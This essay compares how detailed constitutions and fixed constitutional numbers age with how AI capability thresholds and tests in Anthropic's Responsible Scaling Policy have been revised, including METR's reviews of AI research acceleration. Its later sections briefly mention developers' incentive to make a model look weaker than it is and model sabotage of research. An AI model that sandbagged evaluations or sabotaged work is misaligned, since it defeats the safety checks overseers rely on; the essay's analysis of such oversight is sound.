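The interpretation depends on how corruption and length are connected, and he accepts that the influence could run either way. Special interests may have captured the founders and written their privileges into the constitution in detail. If that detail then kept corruption going and made the country poorer, controlling for corruption would hide real harm done by long constitutions. Or honest founders in a corrupt country may have written detailed rules to restrain corruption. The country would then be poor because of corruption,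 and the length of its constitution might do no harm.

### Brown's studies of American states

American states are easier to compare than countries because they share a currency, a national government and much of their legal tradition. Brown (2022) argues in *The Dead Hand's Grip* that a specific constitution restricts what a state can do, so the state has to amend it more often. He followed 49 states over twenty years, leaving out Alabama because of its many single-county amendments.

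Tsebelis considers this stronger evidence than his own, mainly because Brown could see which changes came first. Brown used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable help to predict another. Past constitutional length helped to predict a state's later income per person, unemployment, inequality and willingness to adopt new policies, but past values of those four did not help to predict length.

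This makes it less likely that weak economies cause long constitutions, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that affects length first and the economy later, such as declining trust in government. Brown found that the states wrote especially long constitutions between 1870 and 1900, when people distrusted political elites. Another limitation is that the tests concern economic and policy outcomes, so they can't settle whether length causes amendments.

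Brown had earlier studied how a constitution's length affects the courts. He used a record of every case that state supreme courts decided from 1995 to 1998, and counted those in which judges struck down a law or other state action for violating the state's own constitution. He found 228 such cases, ranging from none to 16 per state.

Amendments and court rulings can affect each other. Frequent amendment may keep a constitution in line with what legislators want to do, so that judges find fewer violations. But unwelcome rulings may provoke legislators into proposing amendments. A simple regression mixes the two effects, and in Brown's data it showed no relationship between amendments and rulings.

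He separated them by using three features that affect how often a state amends its constitution but should not affect its judges directly. These were the size of the legislature, whether proposing an amendment takes more than one simple majority vote, and whether the state limits how many amendments legislators can propose at each election. He then estimated what would happen in a state that was typical in other respects:

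| Change in the constitution | Predicted rulings against the state, 1995–98 |
|---|---|
| Length rises from 14,630 to 31,550 words | From 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Amendments over four years rise from 2 to 8 | From 6.8 to 0.7 |

Brown acknowledges that the three features predict amendments only weakly, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. He got similar results with a method designed for weak predictors. The pattern also faded, as it should, when he looked at rulings based on the federal Constitution.

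If Brown is right, detail causes the most trouble in court when nobody updates it. This gives some support to Versteeg and Zackin, who think detail works best when amendment is easy. But Brown also reports that legislatures proposed 89 per cent of the amendments that states adopted between 1994 and 2013. Judges may therefore find fewer violations partly because legislators have persuaded voters to relax the rules, which would reduce conflict without giving voters more control.

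### Other explanations for the link

Amendments add words, so frequent amendment may make constitutions longer. Suppose two states each adopt a constitution of 10,000 words, and every amendment adds 200. One state amends its constitution once a decade and the other five times a decade. After a century, the first constitution has 12,000 words and the second has 20,000. A researcher would find that the longer constitution has the higher amendment rate, even though its length didn't cause the amendments. Alabama's constitution is an extreme case of such growth. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a constitution's length at adoption with its later amendments.

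In a regression by Tsebelis, the number of amendments does not help to predict a constitution's length. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the regression also controls for detail, measured as words per subject. An amendment that adds words to an existing subject increases detail, so the control removes much of the effect in question.

Easy amendment rules could also explain both detail and frequent amendment, if drafters include more detail when they know it can easily be changed. If so, shortening a constitution without changing its amendment rules might not make amendments much rarer. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because neither Tsebelis nor Brown found that longer constitutions have easier formal amendment rules. But a real relationship can fail to show up when the measure of rigidity is crude.

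In their later work, Versteeg and Zackin measured entrenchment by how often people actually amend a constitution, rather than by its formal amendment rules. They argued that political norms can make the same rule easy to use in one country and hard to use in another. This may be true, but their measure makes the explanation circular. If a constitution counts as flexible because people amend it often, its flexibility cannot also explain why they do.

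Some countries may amend their constitutions more often out of habit. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued in 2015 that where amendment is routine, as in India, Mexico and Brazil, each amendment matters less and people resist it less. Habit would help to explain why Norway and Japan, whose constitutions are equally short, have such different amendment records. Tsebelis rejects this view and blames frequent amendment on founders who put too much in their constitutions. But length explains only 8 per cent of the variation in his own figures, so habit could still explain much of the rest.

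Legal tradition is another possible cause of frequent revision. Ginsburg estimates that, other things being equal, constitutions in former British colonies are about 13,000 words longer than others. He attributes this to the British style of drafting statutes, which uses more words without covering more subjects or settling more detail. Thirteen of the 25 national constitutions with the highest revision rates in Versteeg and Zackin's table belong to countries once under British rule, including India, Singapore and Malaysia. In these countries a long text may not be especially detailed, and a parliament used to changing the law by statute may find it natural to amend the constitution too.

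The comparison between American states is less open to this objection, because the states have more similar drafting styles and political habits. Lutz's basic point is also hard to dispute, since a subject that a constitution leaves out never needs an amendment. Detail therefore probably causes some additional amendments. The studies give little idea of how many, and the cross-national ones probably exaggerate the effect.

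### Whether longer constitutions last longer

Several studies have found that long constitutions last longer than short ones, which suggests that their frequent amendment is not a sign of failure. In *Was James Madison Wrong?*, Hammons (1999) examined the 145 constitutions that American states had used since 1776 and found that the longer, more detailed ones survived for longer. Scholars had assumed the opposite, largely because the US Constitution is short and has lasted so long.

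Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, studied national constitutions since 1789 using a kind of model that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the risk that a constitution will end in a given year, and it can include constitutions still in force, whose final age nobody knows. About half of all constitutions ended by age 18, and 19 per cent reached age 50.

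Elkins and colleagues expected long constitutions to end sooner, because specific commitments are more likely to get in a government's way. To their surprise, long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones when other factors were equal. Ease of amendment mattered much more. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that was fairly hard to amend. To avoid circularity, they estimated ease of amendment from the amendment procedure rather than directly from the number of amendments.

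Two years later, they offered a theory that fitted the surprising result. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) argued that specificity, along with flexibility and public inclusion, helps constitutions last. They compared the US Constitution, which has little of any of these, to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and died at 122. In their view, copying the US Constitution because it is old is like taking up smoking because of her.

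Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, sets out their three reasons why specificity might help:

- Drafters who discuss details find out what the other side wants and can deal with likely disputes in advance.
- Negotiating details takes effort, and parties who have invested more in a bargain are less willing to abandon it.
- People have a stronger reason to keep a specific text up to date.

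These are plausible reasons, but the authors added specificity to their theory after seeing the result, so the same data cannot test that addition. The evidence from American states also conflicts, since Daniel Berkowitz and Karen Clay reported in 2005 that shorter state constitutions were more durable, the opposite of what Hammons found. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that detail makes people replace a constitution sooner.

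Whether New Hampshire's constitution counts as detailed depends on what one means by detail. Friedman describes the 1784 constitution, still in force, as a model of detail compared with the one it replaced. The 1776 version was almost an outline and had no amendment procedure. But at about 9,200 words, the present constitution is one of the shortest in the country.

### The survival of a document and of its provisions

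Detail can lead to more amendments and still help a constitution last, because amending a provision is often an alternative to replacing the whole document. For example, legislators in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions in the 1990s and 2000s to let presidents run again, and the constitutions survived. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced legislatures that opposed such amendments, and both oversaw the adoption of new constitutions that let them stay in office longer.

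Elkins and colleagues use these cases to show how flexibility lets a constitution survive. Measured by survival, the first three constitutions were successes, although each had failed to enforce its term limit. Someone who had entrenched that limit to stop an ambitious president would be unlikely to call them successes.

Norway has amended its 1814 constitution, one of the oldest in the world, in more than half of the years since it was adopted. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, associates judicial review and a fairly low threshold for amendment with longer-lasting constitutions. But frequent amendment doesn't guarantee that a constitution will last. Louisiana has the highest revision rate of any American state and has had 11 constitutions, more than any other state.

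Even when people replace a constitution, much of its content may remain. Versteeg and Zackin cite a finding by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton that a new constitution matches the old one on 81 per cent of topics, compared with 97 per cent for an amended one. In 1861 Louisiana adopted a new constitution that differed from the old one only in replacing "United States" with "Confederate States". A researcher who counted documents would still record this as a replacement.

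The difference also affects how to read the link between length and amendments. Suppose one constitution has 50 provisions and another has 500, and each provision has a 1 per cent chance of being amended each year, independently of the others.

| | 50 provisions | 500 provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected amendments per year | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share of years with at least one amendment | 39% | 99% |
| Chance that a given provision lasts 50 years unchanged | 61% | 61% |

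If one constitution has ten times as many provisions as another, and each provision is equally likely to be amended, the longer constitution will have about ten times as many amendments and could change almost every year. A high amendment rate may therefore show only that a constitution contains many provisions, not that detailed provisions are more likely to be amended.

Versteeg and Zackin's averages are consistent with this. The revision rate per thousand words is about 0.009 for the US Constitution and just under 0.010 for both national and state constitutions. Three averages are weak evidence, and revision rates don't show when a year had many amendments. But these figures don't suggest that people revise long constitutions more often than length alone would predict.

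Some provisions must be more likely to be amended than others. Brazil's constitution had 62 amendments in its first twenty years, and the political scientists Cláudio Couto and Rogério Arantes found that most came from the executive branch and were meant to carry out public policies. They classified about 30 per cent of the constitution's provisions as policy. This suggests that amendments concentrate on the provisions that governments encounter while governing, as Tsebelis expects.

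A precise rule can still last if enough people support it. Mexico has revised its constitutions in about half of all years, but no president has served a second term under the 1917 constitution, which limits presidents to one. Legislators loosened the limit in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón, a former president, could run again. He won but was assassinated before taking office, and legislators later restored the one-term limit.

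## What happens to numbers written into constitutions

Mexico's one-term limit restricts presidents in the same way today as it did in 1917. The effect of a fixed sum of money or share of the economy is less stable. Drafters choose the number for the conditions they know, and later generations may find it trivial, inconvenient or unaffordable. A few well-known provisions show what can happen next, but not how often each outcome occurs, because people write mostly about the numbers that cause trouble.

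### The twenty-dollar clause

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars". The states ratified it on 15 December 1791, according to the Reagan Library, and nobody has changed the figure since.

The right mattered a great deal at the time because opponents of the Constitution thought juries could protect people from bad laws and biased judges. According to the National Constitution Center, Alexander Hamilton admitted that the lack of this right was the most successful objection to the draft. James Madison wrote the amendment because he feared that critics might otherwise call a second convention.

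American prices have risen by about 1.5 per cent a year on average since 1791, although estimates for the early years are rough. Over 235 years, that multiplies prices by 1.015²³⁵, or about 33. A threshold with the same purchasing power would now be $20 × 33, or about $660. The clause originally excluded disputes worth up to several weeks of a labourer's pay. Someone on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour now earns $20 in less than three hours, so the threshold excludes almost nothing.

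Nobody has had much reason to correct this. Inflation has extended the right to smaller disputes, and Congress can keep small cases out of the federal courts by other means. In 1789 it set a minimum of $500 for most suits between citizens of different states. It has raised that minimum five times, most recently to $75,000 in 1996, an increase well ahead of inflation.

Inflation can also make a fixed dollar limit stricter. Since 1842, Rhode Island's legislature has needed the voters' consent to borrow more than $50,000, except in emergencies such as war. That sum would now barely pay one employee for a year, so the clause bans nearly all borrowing without a referendum.

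### Borrowing outside a debt limit

A very tight debt limit gives legislators a strong reason to borrow in ways that don't count towards it. Many of the states that adopted debt limits after the canal failures of the 1840s later did this through public authorities, which are corporations that a legislature creates for a particular purpose. *Obligations of a State-Created Authority*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes the usual arrangement. The legislature lets the authority sell bonds and repay them from its own revenues, and declares that the state does not owe the money. Courts then have to decide whether the bonds are really state debt.

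An authority that builds a toll bridge can repay its lenders from the tolls. If too few drivers use the bridge, the lenders lose money and taxpayers owe nothing. Debt limits were meant to protect taxpayers, so their drafters were arguably not worried about such revenue bonds.

An authority can borrow to build even a prison, which earns no tolls, and lease it to the state. The state pays rent out of taxes, and the authority uses the rent to repay its lenders. In another version, the state treasurer promises to make the payments if future legislatures vote the money. Because no legislature has to do so, the state has no debt in the legal sense. But refusing would damage the state's credit, so lenders expect to be repaid.

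New York's experience suggests they are right. When its Urban Development Corporation defaulted on notes that the state had not formally guaranteed, the state provided the money anyway, according to City Journal's *Cranking the Debt Machine*. By September 1990 New York's authorities owed $52.1 billion, nine times as much as the state owed in its own name.

New Jersey's highest court accepted bonds of this kind in 2003, after a long challenge. The state's debt limit dates from 1844, and the court thought it almost impossible to use a clause that old to separate acceptable from unacceptable forms of modern borrowing. Most state courts that have considered the question agree. An opinion in *Lonegan v. State* quotes the attorney general's point that the court had been approving such bonds for more than fifty years. Whether or not the other branches should have relied on those rulings, the opinion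 added, "the reliance itself is incontestable". The longer a court lets a government borrow in a way that avoids a limit, the more the government borrows that way, and the more disruptive it becomes to stop.

In 2008, New Jersey's voters amended the state constitution to require their approval for most new bonds whose repayment depends on future legislatures' votes.

Debt limits can still restrain the borrowing they do cover. *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing* (1996) compared how much debt American states had guaranteed with their full credit. States that banned such debt or required a referendum had less of it than states that required only a legislative supermajority or tied the limit to revenue. It also found that states did not generally issue unguaranteed debt to get around their constitutions. New York and New Jersey may therefore be exceptions, and some states created public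 authorities simply to build projects such as toll bridges, not to avoid debt limits.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany amended its constitutional debt limit in 2025, after its constitutional court had blocked one way of getting around it. The limit, known as the debt brake, was added to the constitution, the Basic Law, in 2009. It allows the federal government a structural deficit, meaning the deficit after removing the effects of booms and recessions, of at most 0.35 per cent of GDP. For an economy of €4 trillion, that is €14 billion a year. The original rule allowed the states no structural deficit. Lucke and Meyer (2026) compare the debt brake to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. Anthropic's employees described their safety policy in much the same way.

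Because the limit is a share of GDP, inflation could not make it trivial. But the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine created spending demands that the limit's drafters had not planned for. In 2022 the German parliament amended the Basic Law to allow a separate €100 billion fund for the armed forces. The government also tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023.

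In March 2025 the parliament made three larger changes, which appear in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* (2025), the official text:

- Borrowing for defence, civil protection, intelligence, cybersecurity and aid to countries under illegal attack no longer counts once spending on these purposes passes 1 per cent of GDP.
- The states may together borrow up to 0.35 per cent of GDP a year.
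- The federal government may borrow up to €500 billion outside the limit for additional investment in infrastructure and climate neutrality.

If GDP is €4 trillion and defence and the related items cost €100 billion, the government can borrow €60 billion of that without counting it towards the federal borrowing limit. That limit is still 0.35 per cent of GDP, so someone who checked only whether the number had changed would miss the most important part of the reform.

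The amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The lower house, the Bundestag, approved it by 512 votes to 206, according to *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse*, a record of the vote. The two parties negotiating to form the next government, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, had too few seats to pass it alone and needed the Greens, according to Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*.

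Voters had elected a new Bundestag in February, but it had not yet met. The same three parties would have held 413 of its 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds. The supermajority rule forced rival parties to negotiate, but their leaders could still choose to hold the vote in the parliament where they had enough seats.

IamExpat reports that Friedrich Merz, then about to become chancellor, argued that Germany had to exempt defence from the debt brake to increase its security in uncertain times. The Bundesbank's *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (2025) calls the extra borrowing understandable for a while, but warns that sound public finances are no longer guaranteed in the long run if borrowing for defence is unlimited. A commission on further reform reportedly could not agree, and the finance minister was to receive three competing proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission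 zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026).

### Costa Rica's 8 per cent for education

In 2011 Costa Rica raised the minimum share of GDP that its constitution reserves for public education from 6 to 8 per cent. The legislature also approved transitional clauses that let governments spend less until 2014 (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2011), but the Universidad de Costa Rica points out that no government has reached 8 per cent since the reform.

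Colypro (2024), a professional association of teachers, compares the education ministry's initial budget with GDP:

| Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 6.92% |
| 2017 | 7.47% |
| 2020 | 7.32% |
| 2023 | 5.37% |
| 2025 | 4.92% |

Other sources put the 2025 figure at about 5 per cent. Raising that to 8 per cent would mean increasing the budget by 60 per cent.

Part of the cause is an ordinary law passed in 2018, known as the fiscal rule, which caps the growth of public spending. The Programa Estado de la Nación's *Carpeta de prensa*, which summarises a national report on education, also blames political choice, because governments cut education by more than the fiscal rule required. It adds that the 8 per cent agreement set no priorities and no way of checking what the money achieved. The researchers don't think the number itself was unreasonable. They estimate that dealing with the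 school system's main problems would cost about 8.5 per cent of GDP.

Defining the number has also been a problem. Legislators were supposed to pass a law by August 2012 on how to measure the 8 per cent, and *Cumplimiento del párrafo segundo del artículo 78 de la Constitución Política* records that they missed the deadline. Since 2020 the government has counted the budget of a vocational training institute towards the total, according to CONARE, the council of public university rectors. This brings the total closer to the target without any new spending on schools.

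In 2016 Costa Rica's constitutional court ruled against the ministry's spending plan for 2015 and warned the government and the legislature not to repeat the omission. In June 2025, almost eighteen months after the 2023 budget year ended, it held that that year's budget was unconstitutional and that the 8 per cent requirement takes priority over the fiscal rule.

Five months after that ruling, the Ministerio de Educación Pública announced in its *Comunicación oficial del MEP sobre los temas planteados para la manifestación* (2025) that 8 per cent was not possible in the short term. The ministry's 2026 budget rose by 5.6 per cent. If GDP grew by the 6.34 per cent assumed in the national report's projections, education's share of GDP would have fallen slightly again. Some legislators have proposed exempting education from the fiscal rule through the Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley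 para excluir la inversión en educación pública* (2026), but an exemption would only remove an obstacle, not provide the money.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution required education spending to rise by at least 0.5 per cent of GDP each year until it reached 6 per cent. After 15 years, neither education nor health spending had met its target, according to Primicias' *Salud y educación* (2023).

### A minimum wage that follows prices

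Florida's voters added a minimum wage to their constitution in 2004. The original text, in the Florida Division of Elections' *Florida Minimum Wage Amendment*, set the wage at $6.15 an hour and tied it to inflation. By 2020 the wage had risen 39 per cent, to $8.56, without another amendment.

Voters amended the provision anyway that year. Fortune (2020) reported about 61 per cent support, just above the 60 per cent that Florida requires. The formula had kept the wage's purchasing power roughly constant, but supporters wanted workers to be able to buy more. The new text raised the wage to $10 in 2021 and then by a dollar a year until it reached $15 on 30 September 2026. Indexing will resume with the next increase, due on 1 January 2028 (Lowndes, *Florida’s Minimum Wage Reaches $15.00 on September 30, 2026*). If prices rise by 3 per cent over the relevant year, the wage will rise to $15.45.

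The Florida Constitution's *Florida minimum wage* section names the index, the US Department of Labor's measure of consumer prices for urban wage earners. The drafters also allowed for "a successor index" in case the department replaced it. They took less care with the calculation, which the text assigns to the state's Agency for Workforce Innovation. Florida abolished that agency in 2011, so another has had to take over.

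The legislature may also raise the wage above the formula by ordinary law, but the text gives it no power to lower it below that. This combines an automatic update with easy changes in one direction, as with the tests that a developer could tighten but not loosen on its own.

Randolph's wheat formula for senators' pay had the same aim in 1787, but he had no official consumer price index to use.

### Why the outcomes differed

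A fixed sum can lose its meaning and still go unamended if the people who could change it have little to gain. The twenty-dollar clause harms hardly anyone, and changing it would take the consent of 38 states. Rhode Island's debt limit has become more of a nuisance, but the legislature can still ask voters for permission to borrow, which an absolute ban would not allow.

Governments are more likely to get around a limit when they have a close substitute for what it restricts and courts accept it. New Jersey's judges let the legislature borrow through public authorities, so it did not need to ask for a new debt limit. German judges blocked one way around the country's debt limit in 2023, and the next government had to find a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution. An amendment also needs a coalition that wants the same change, which even a strict court cannot create.

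Costa Rica's judges were strict too, yet the government still missed its target. A limit on borrowing is easier to enforce because lenders don't want bonds that a court might declare invalid and have their own lawyers check that the bonds are legal. Nobody has a similar financial reason to refuse to deal with a government that spends too little on schools. Judges can declare a budget unconstitutional, but they can't easily raise taxes or decide which other services to cut.

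Florida's minimum wage formula worked because private employers pay the wage, underpaid workers can sue for double what they are owed, and the federal department that publishes the inflation index has no stake in the result. These explanations rest on one or two cases each, and the same conditions might lead to a different outcome in another country.

### Whether AI has anything like a price index

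Legislators could easily index the sums of money in AI law, such as California's $500 million revenue threshold and $1 million maximum penalty, to consumer prices. This would keep inflation from eroding them as it did the twenty-dollar clause, but AI rules go out of date for other reasons.

Developers can count training computation, but no government publishes an accepted index of how much ability a given amount of it produces. Suppose one group of researchers estimates that the computation needed for a given ability halves every six months, and another estimates every twelve. After three years, an adjusted threshold that began at 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ on the faster estimate and 1.3 × 10²⁴ on the slower, an eightfold difference. By comparison, if two price indexes differed by half a percentage point a year, the two adjusted values of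 Florida's $15 minimum wage would differ by about 22 cents after three years.

Capability is harder still to measure. Private organisations combine test results into overall scores, but they choose the tests and have to replace them as models improve. Government statisticians also replace the goods in a price index, but shops have little reason to design their products around the index. AI developers compete for high scores and can train their models on similar questions. If a high score brought expensive safeguards, developers would instead have a reason to make a model look weaker than it is.

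Indexing a biological weapons threshold to average AI ability would also be a mistake. Florida raises its minimum wage with prices to keep purchasing power the same, whereas a weapons threshold is meant to keep the danger the same. A threshold that rose with average ability would eventually exempt models that could help a novice make a weapon, merely because many other models could too.

Drafters would need to know how much more likely a novice is to succeed with the model than without it. Trials with harmless laboratory tasks can estimate this, but they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and what other help they have. No statistical agency publishes such an estimate every month, the way the US Department of Labor publishes consumer prices.

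## How AI capability thresholds and tests have aged

No statistical agency measures what AI models can do, so each developer has had to define its own thresholds and choose its own tests. Anthropic logs every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy and usually gives a reason, so outsiders can see which parts went out of date and how quickly.

### Nine versions in three years

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The revisions came at uneven intervals. Version 1.0 lasted almost 13 months. Three versions followed in seven months and, after a nine-month gap, five more came out in less than five months.

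By the method Versteeg and Zackin used for constitutions, Anthropic's policy has a revision rate of 3 ÷ 3, or 1.0, because Anthropic revised it in 2024, 2025 and 2026. But if each year runs from one September anniversary to the next, the first year had no revision and the next two did, so the rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, almost the same as for Louisiana and India. Three years is too short a record to choose between the two figures.

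Anthropic made eight revisions in about 3.2 years, or 2.5 a year. The US Constitution has had 27 amendments in about 237 years, or 0.11 a year, so Anthropic's rate is about 22 times as high. Both rates are averages and don't show how many changes fell in the same year.

This comparison needs care because a constitution's revision rate depends on both how much people want to change it and how hard it is to amend. Anthropic can change its policy by itself, so the policy's revisions mostly reflect the demand for change. We can't infer from them whether a lock would have held. If an outside body had needed to consent, Anthropic might have saved its small corrections for one large revision, or lived with the faults. It might also have drafted more carefully, since getting the wording right the first time matters less when a company can fix it within weeks.

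### What Anthropic changed

The changes fall roughly into three groups. Technical changes alter a threshold, a test, a deadline or a required safeguard. Substantive changes alter what the company promises or who checks it, and editorial changes only clarify the wording.

| Version | Technical | Substantive | Editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New AI research threshold; no more named tests; longer interval between tests | New internal reports and outside input | New definition of "AI Safety Level" |
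| 2.1 (March 2025) | Split of the AI research threshold; new threshold for state weapons programmes | End of the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Narrower security standard | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | New wording of the AI research threshold | Separation of the company's own plans from its advice to the industry | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | | Statement that the company may still choose to pause |
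| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Power for the trustees to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | New rules for reporting on single models | Minor terminology |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Stricter conditions for crossing the AI research threshold | Fewer staff with access to unredacted reports; duty to disclose redactions | Typing errors |

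Seven of the eight revisions changed something technical, and five changed the threshold for AI research. Someone else might sort a few entries differently, but much of the rewriting would still be to technical rules.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed one footnote. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced the number of threats the company had to protect its model weights against at its third safety level. The security standard for that level had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic first put that level's safeguards into effect in the same month.

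Anthropic's reason was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a successful jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. That may well be right, but the company narrowed a requirement just as it was about to apply, which is what people who want to entrench such requirements worry about.

### Tests that lasted a year

Version 1.0 contained detailed instructions for testing. Anthropic had to run a full set of tests every three months, or sooner if a model's training had grown enough. It also had to use computation equal to 1 per cent of a model's training computation on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The tests had to include a safety buffer large enough to give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective computation reached a threshold.

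When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found four places where it had not fully met these requirements:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with tasks it thought better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
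- Nobody had designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because the available techniques could not predict it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these cases had made its models noticeably less safe, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The first two cases support that conclusion, since the delay and the substitution both produced better tests. Nobody knew how to meet the buffer requirement. But a list of required techniques might have caught the missing ones, so that case is a reason to write a better rule.

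Version 2.0 dropped the named tests and required Anthropic to argue, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early.

Anthropic has since gone further. It concedes in both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 that it cannot "give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An appendix adds that lists of required safeguards for future models proved "overly rigid". Schuett and colleagues recommended that regulators start with principles and add rules as they learn, but Anthropic did the reverse, replacing many of its original rules with principles. It hopes its recommendations will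 become more specific again.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that can do AI research more than its other thresholds. Such a model could help build a better one, which could do the same, and dangerous abilities might then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them.

To address the danger of autonomous models, Version 1.0 set a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were. By October 2024 it had decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It kept them only as a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research.

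Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Within a year, Anthropic found the lower level hard to apply, even though a company knows what its junior researchers do. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

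Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the entry-level test. The change helped Anthropic less than the timing suggests. Reaching the level would have required the company to explain how it was limiting the risk of a model sabotaging its work, but it had already started publishing sabotage reports for its most advanced models. Version 3 kept that analysis under a separate threshold.

The rewrite described a dramatic speed-up as one in which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that AI makes researchers twice as productive. The second is easier to achieve, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments, so progress may speed up by much less. In version 3.1, five weeks after the rewrite,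 Anthropic specified that it meant the first, the rate of progress.

A footnote illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means using effective compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses three times as much computation each year and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. To double that rate of progress, the company would need 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

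If the supply of computing power still only triples each year in this example, AI researchers would have to triple the pace at which training methods improve to double overall progress. The methods would have to become 81 ÷ 3, or 27, times as efficient in a year, which is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3).

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026 because version 3.1's threshold could be met even if progress had not sped up. That threshold was progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Suppose effective compute has grown 9-fold a year for several years. Human researchers are running out of ideas, so growth would now slow to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 9-fold. At 3-fold a year, 9-fold growth would take two years, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even though it is no faster than before.

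Anthropic did not want to count such a case, because it was looking for the start of runaway self-improvement. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold. It also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely if the trend continues, whereas version 3.1 required only that it be possible. Anthropic admitted in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

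Models can also cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In under a year and a half, the staff-based test had gone from one junior researcher to the entire research staff.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's assessments of its position changed several times during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of the sample and the questions.

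Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

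METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The exact figure depends on the method:

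| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, from Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the interval for the main estimate and notes that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the tests behind the index. A precise threshold of two helps little when the evidence is compatible with both 1.5 and 2.8.

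The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. The policy counts a doubling only if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. So a new training method invented by humans can double the rate of progress.

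The first reasoning models are a less likely explanation for the latest speed-up because METR's baseline period already includes them. METR also ruled out faster growth in training computation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

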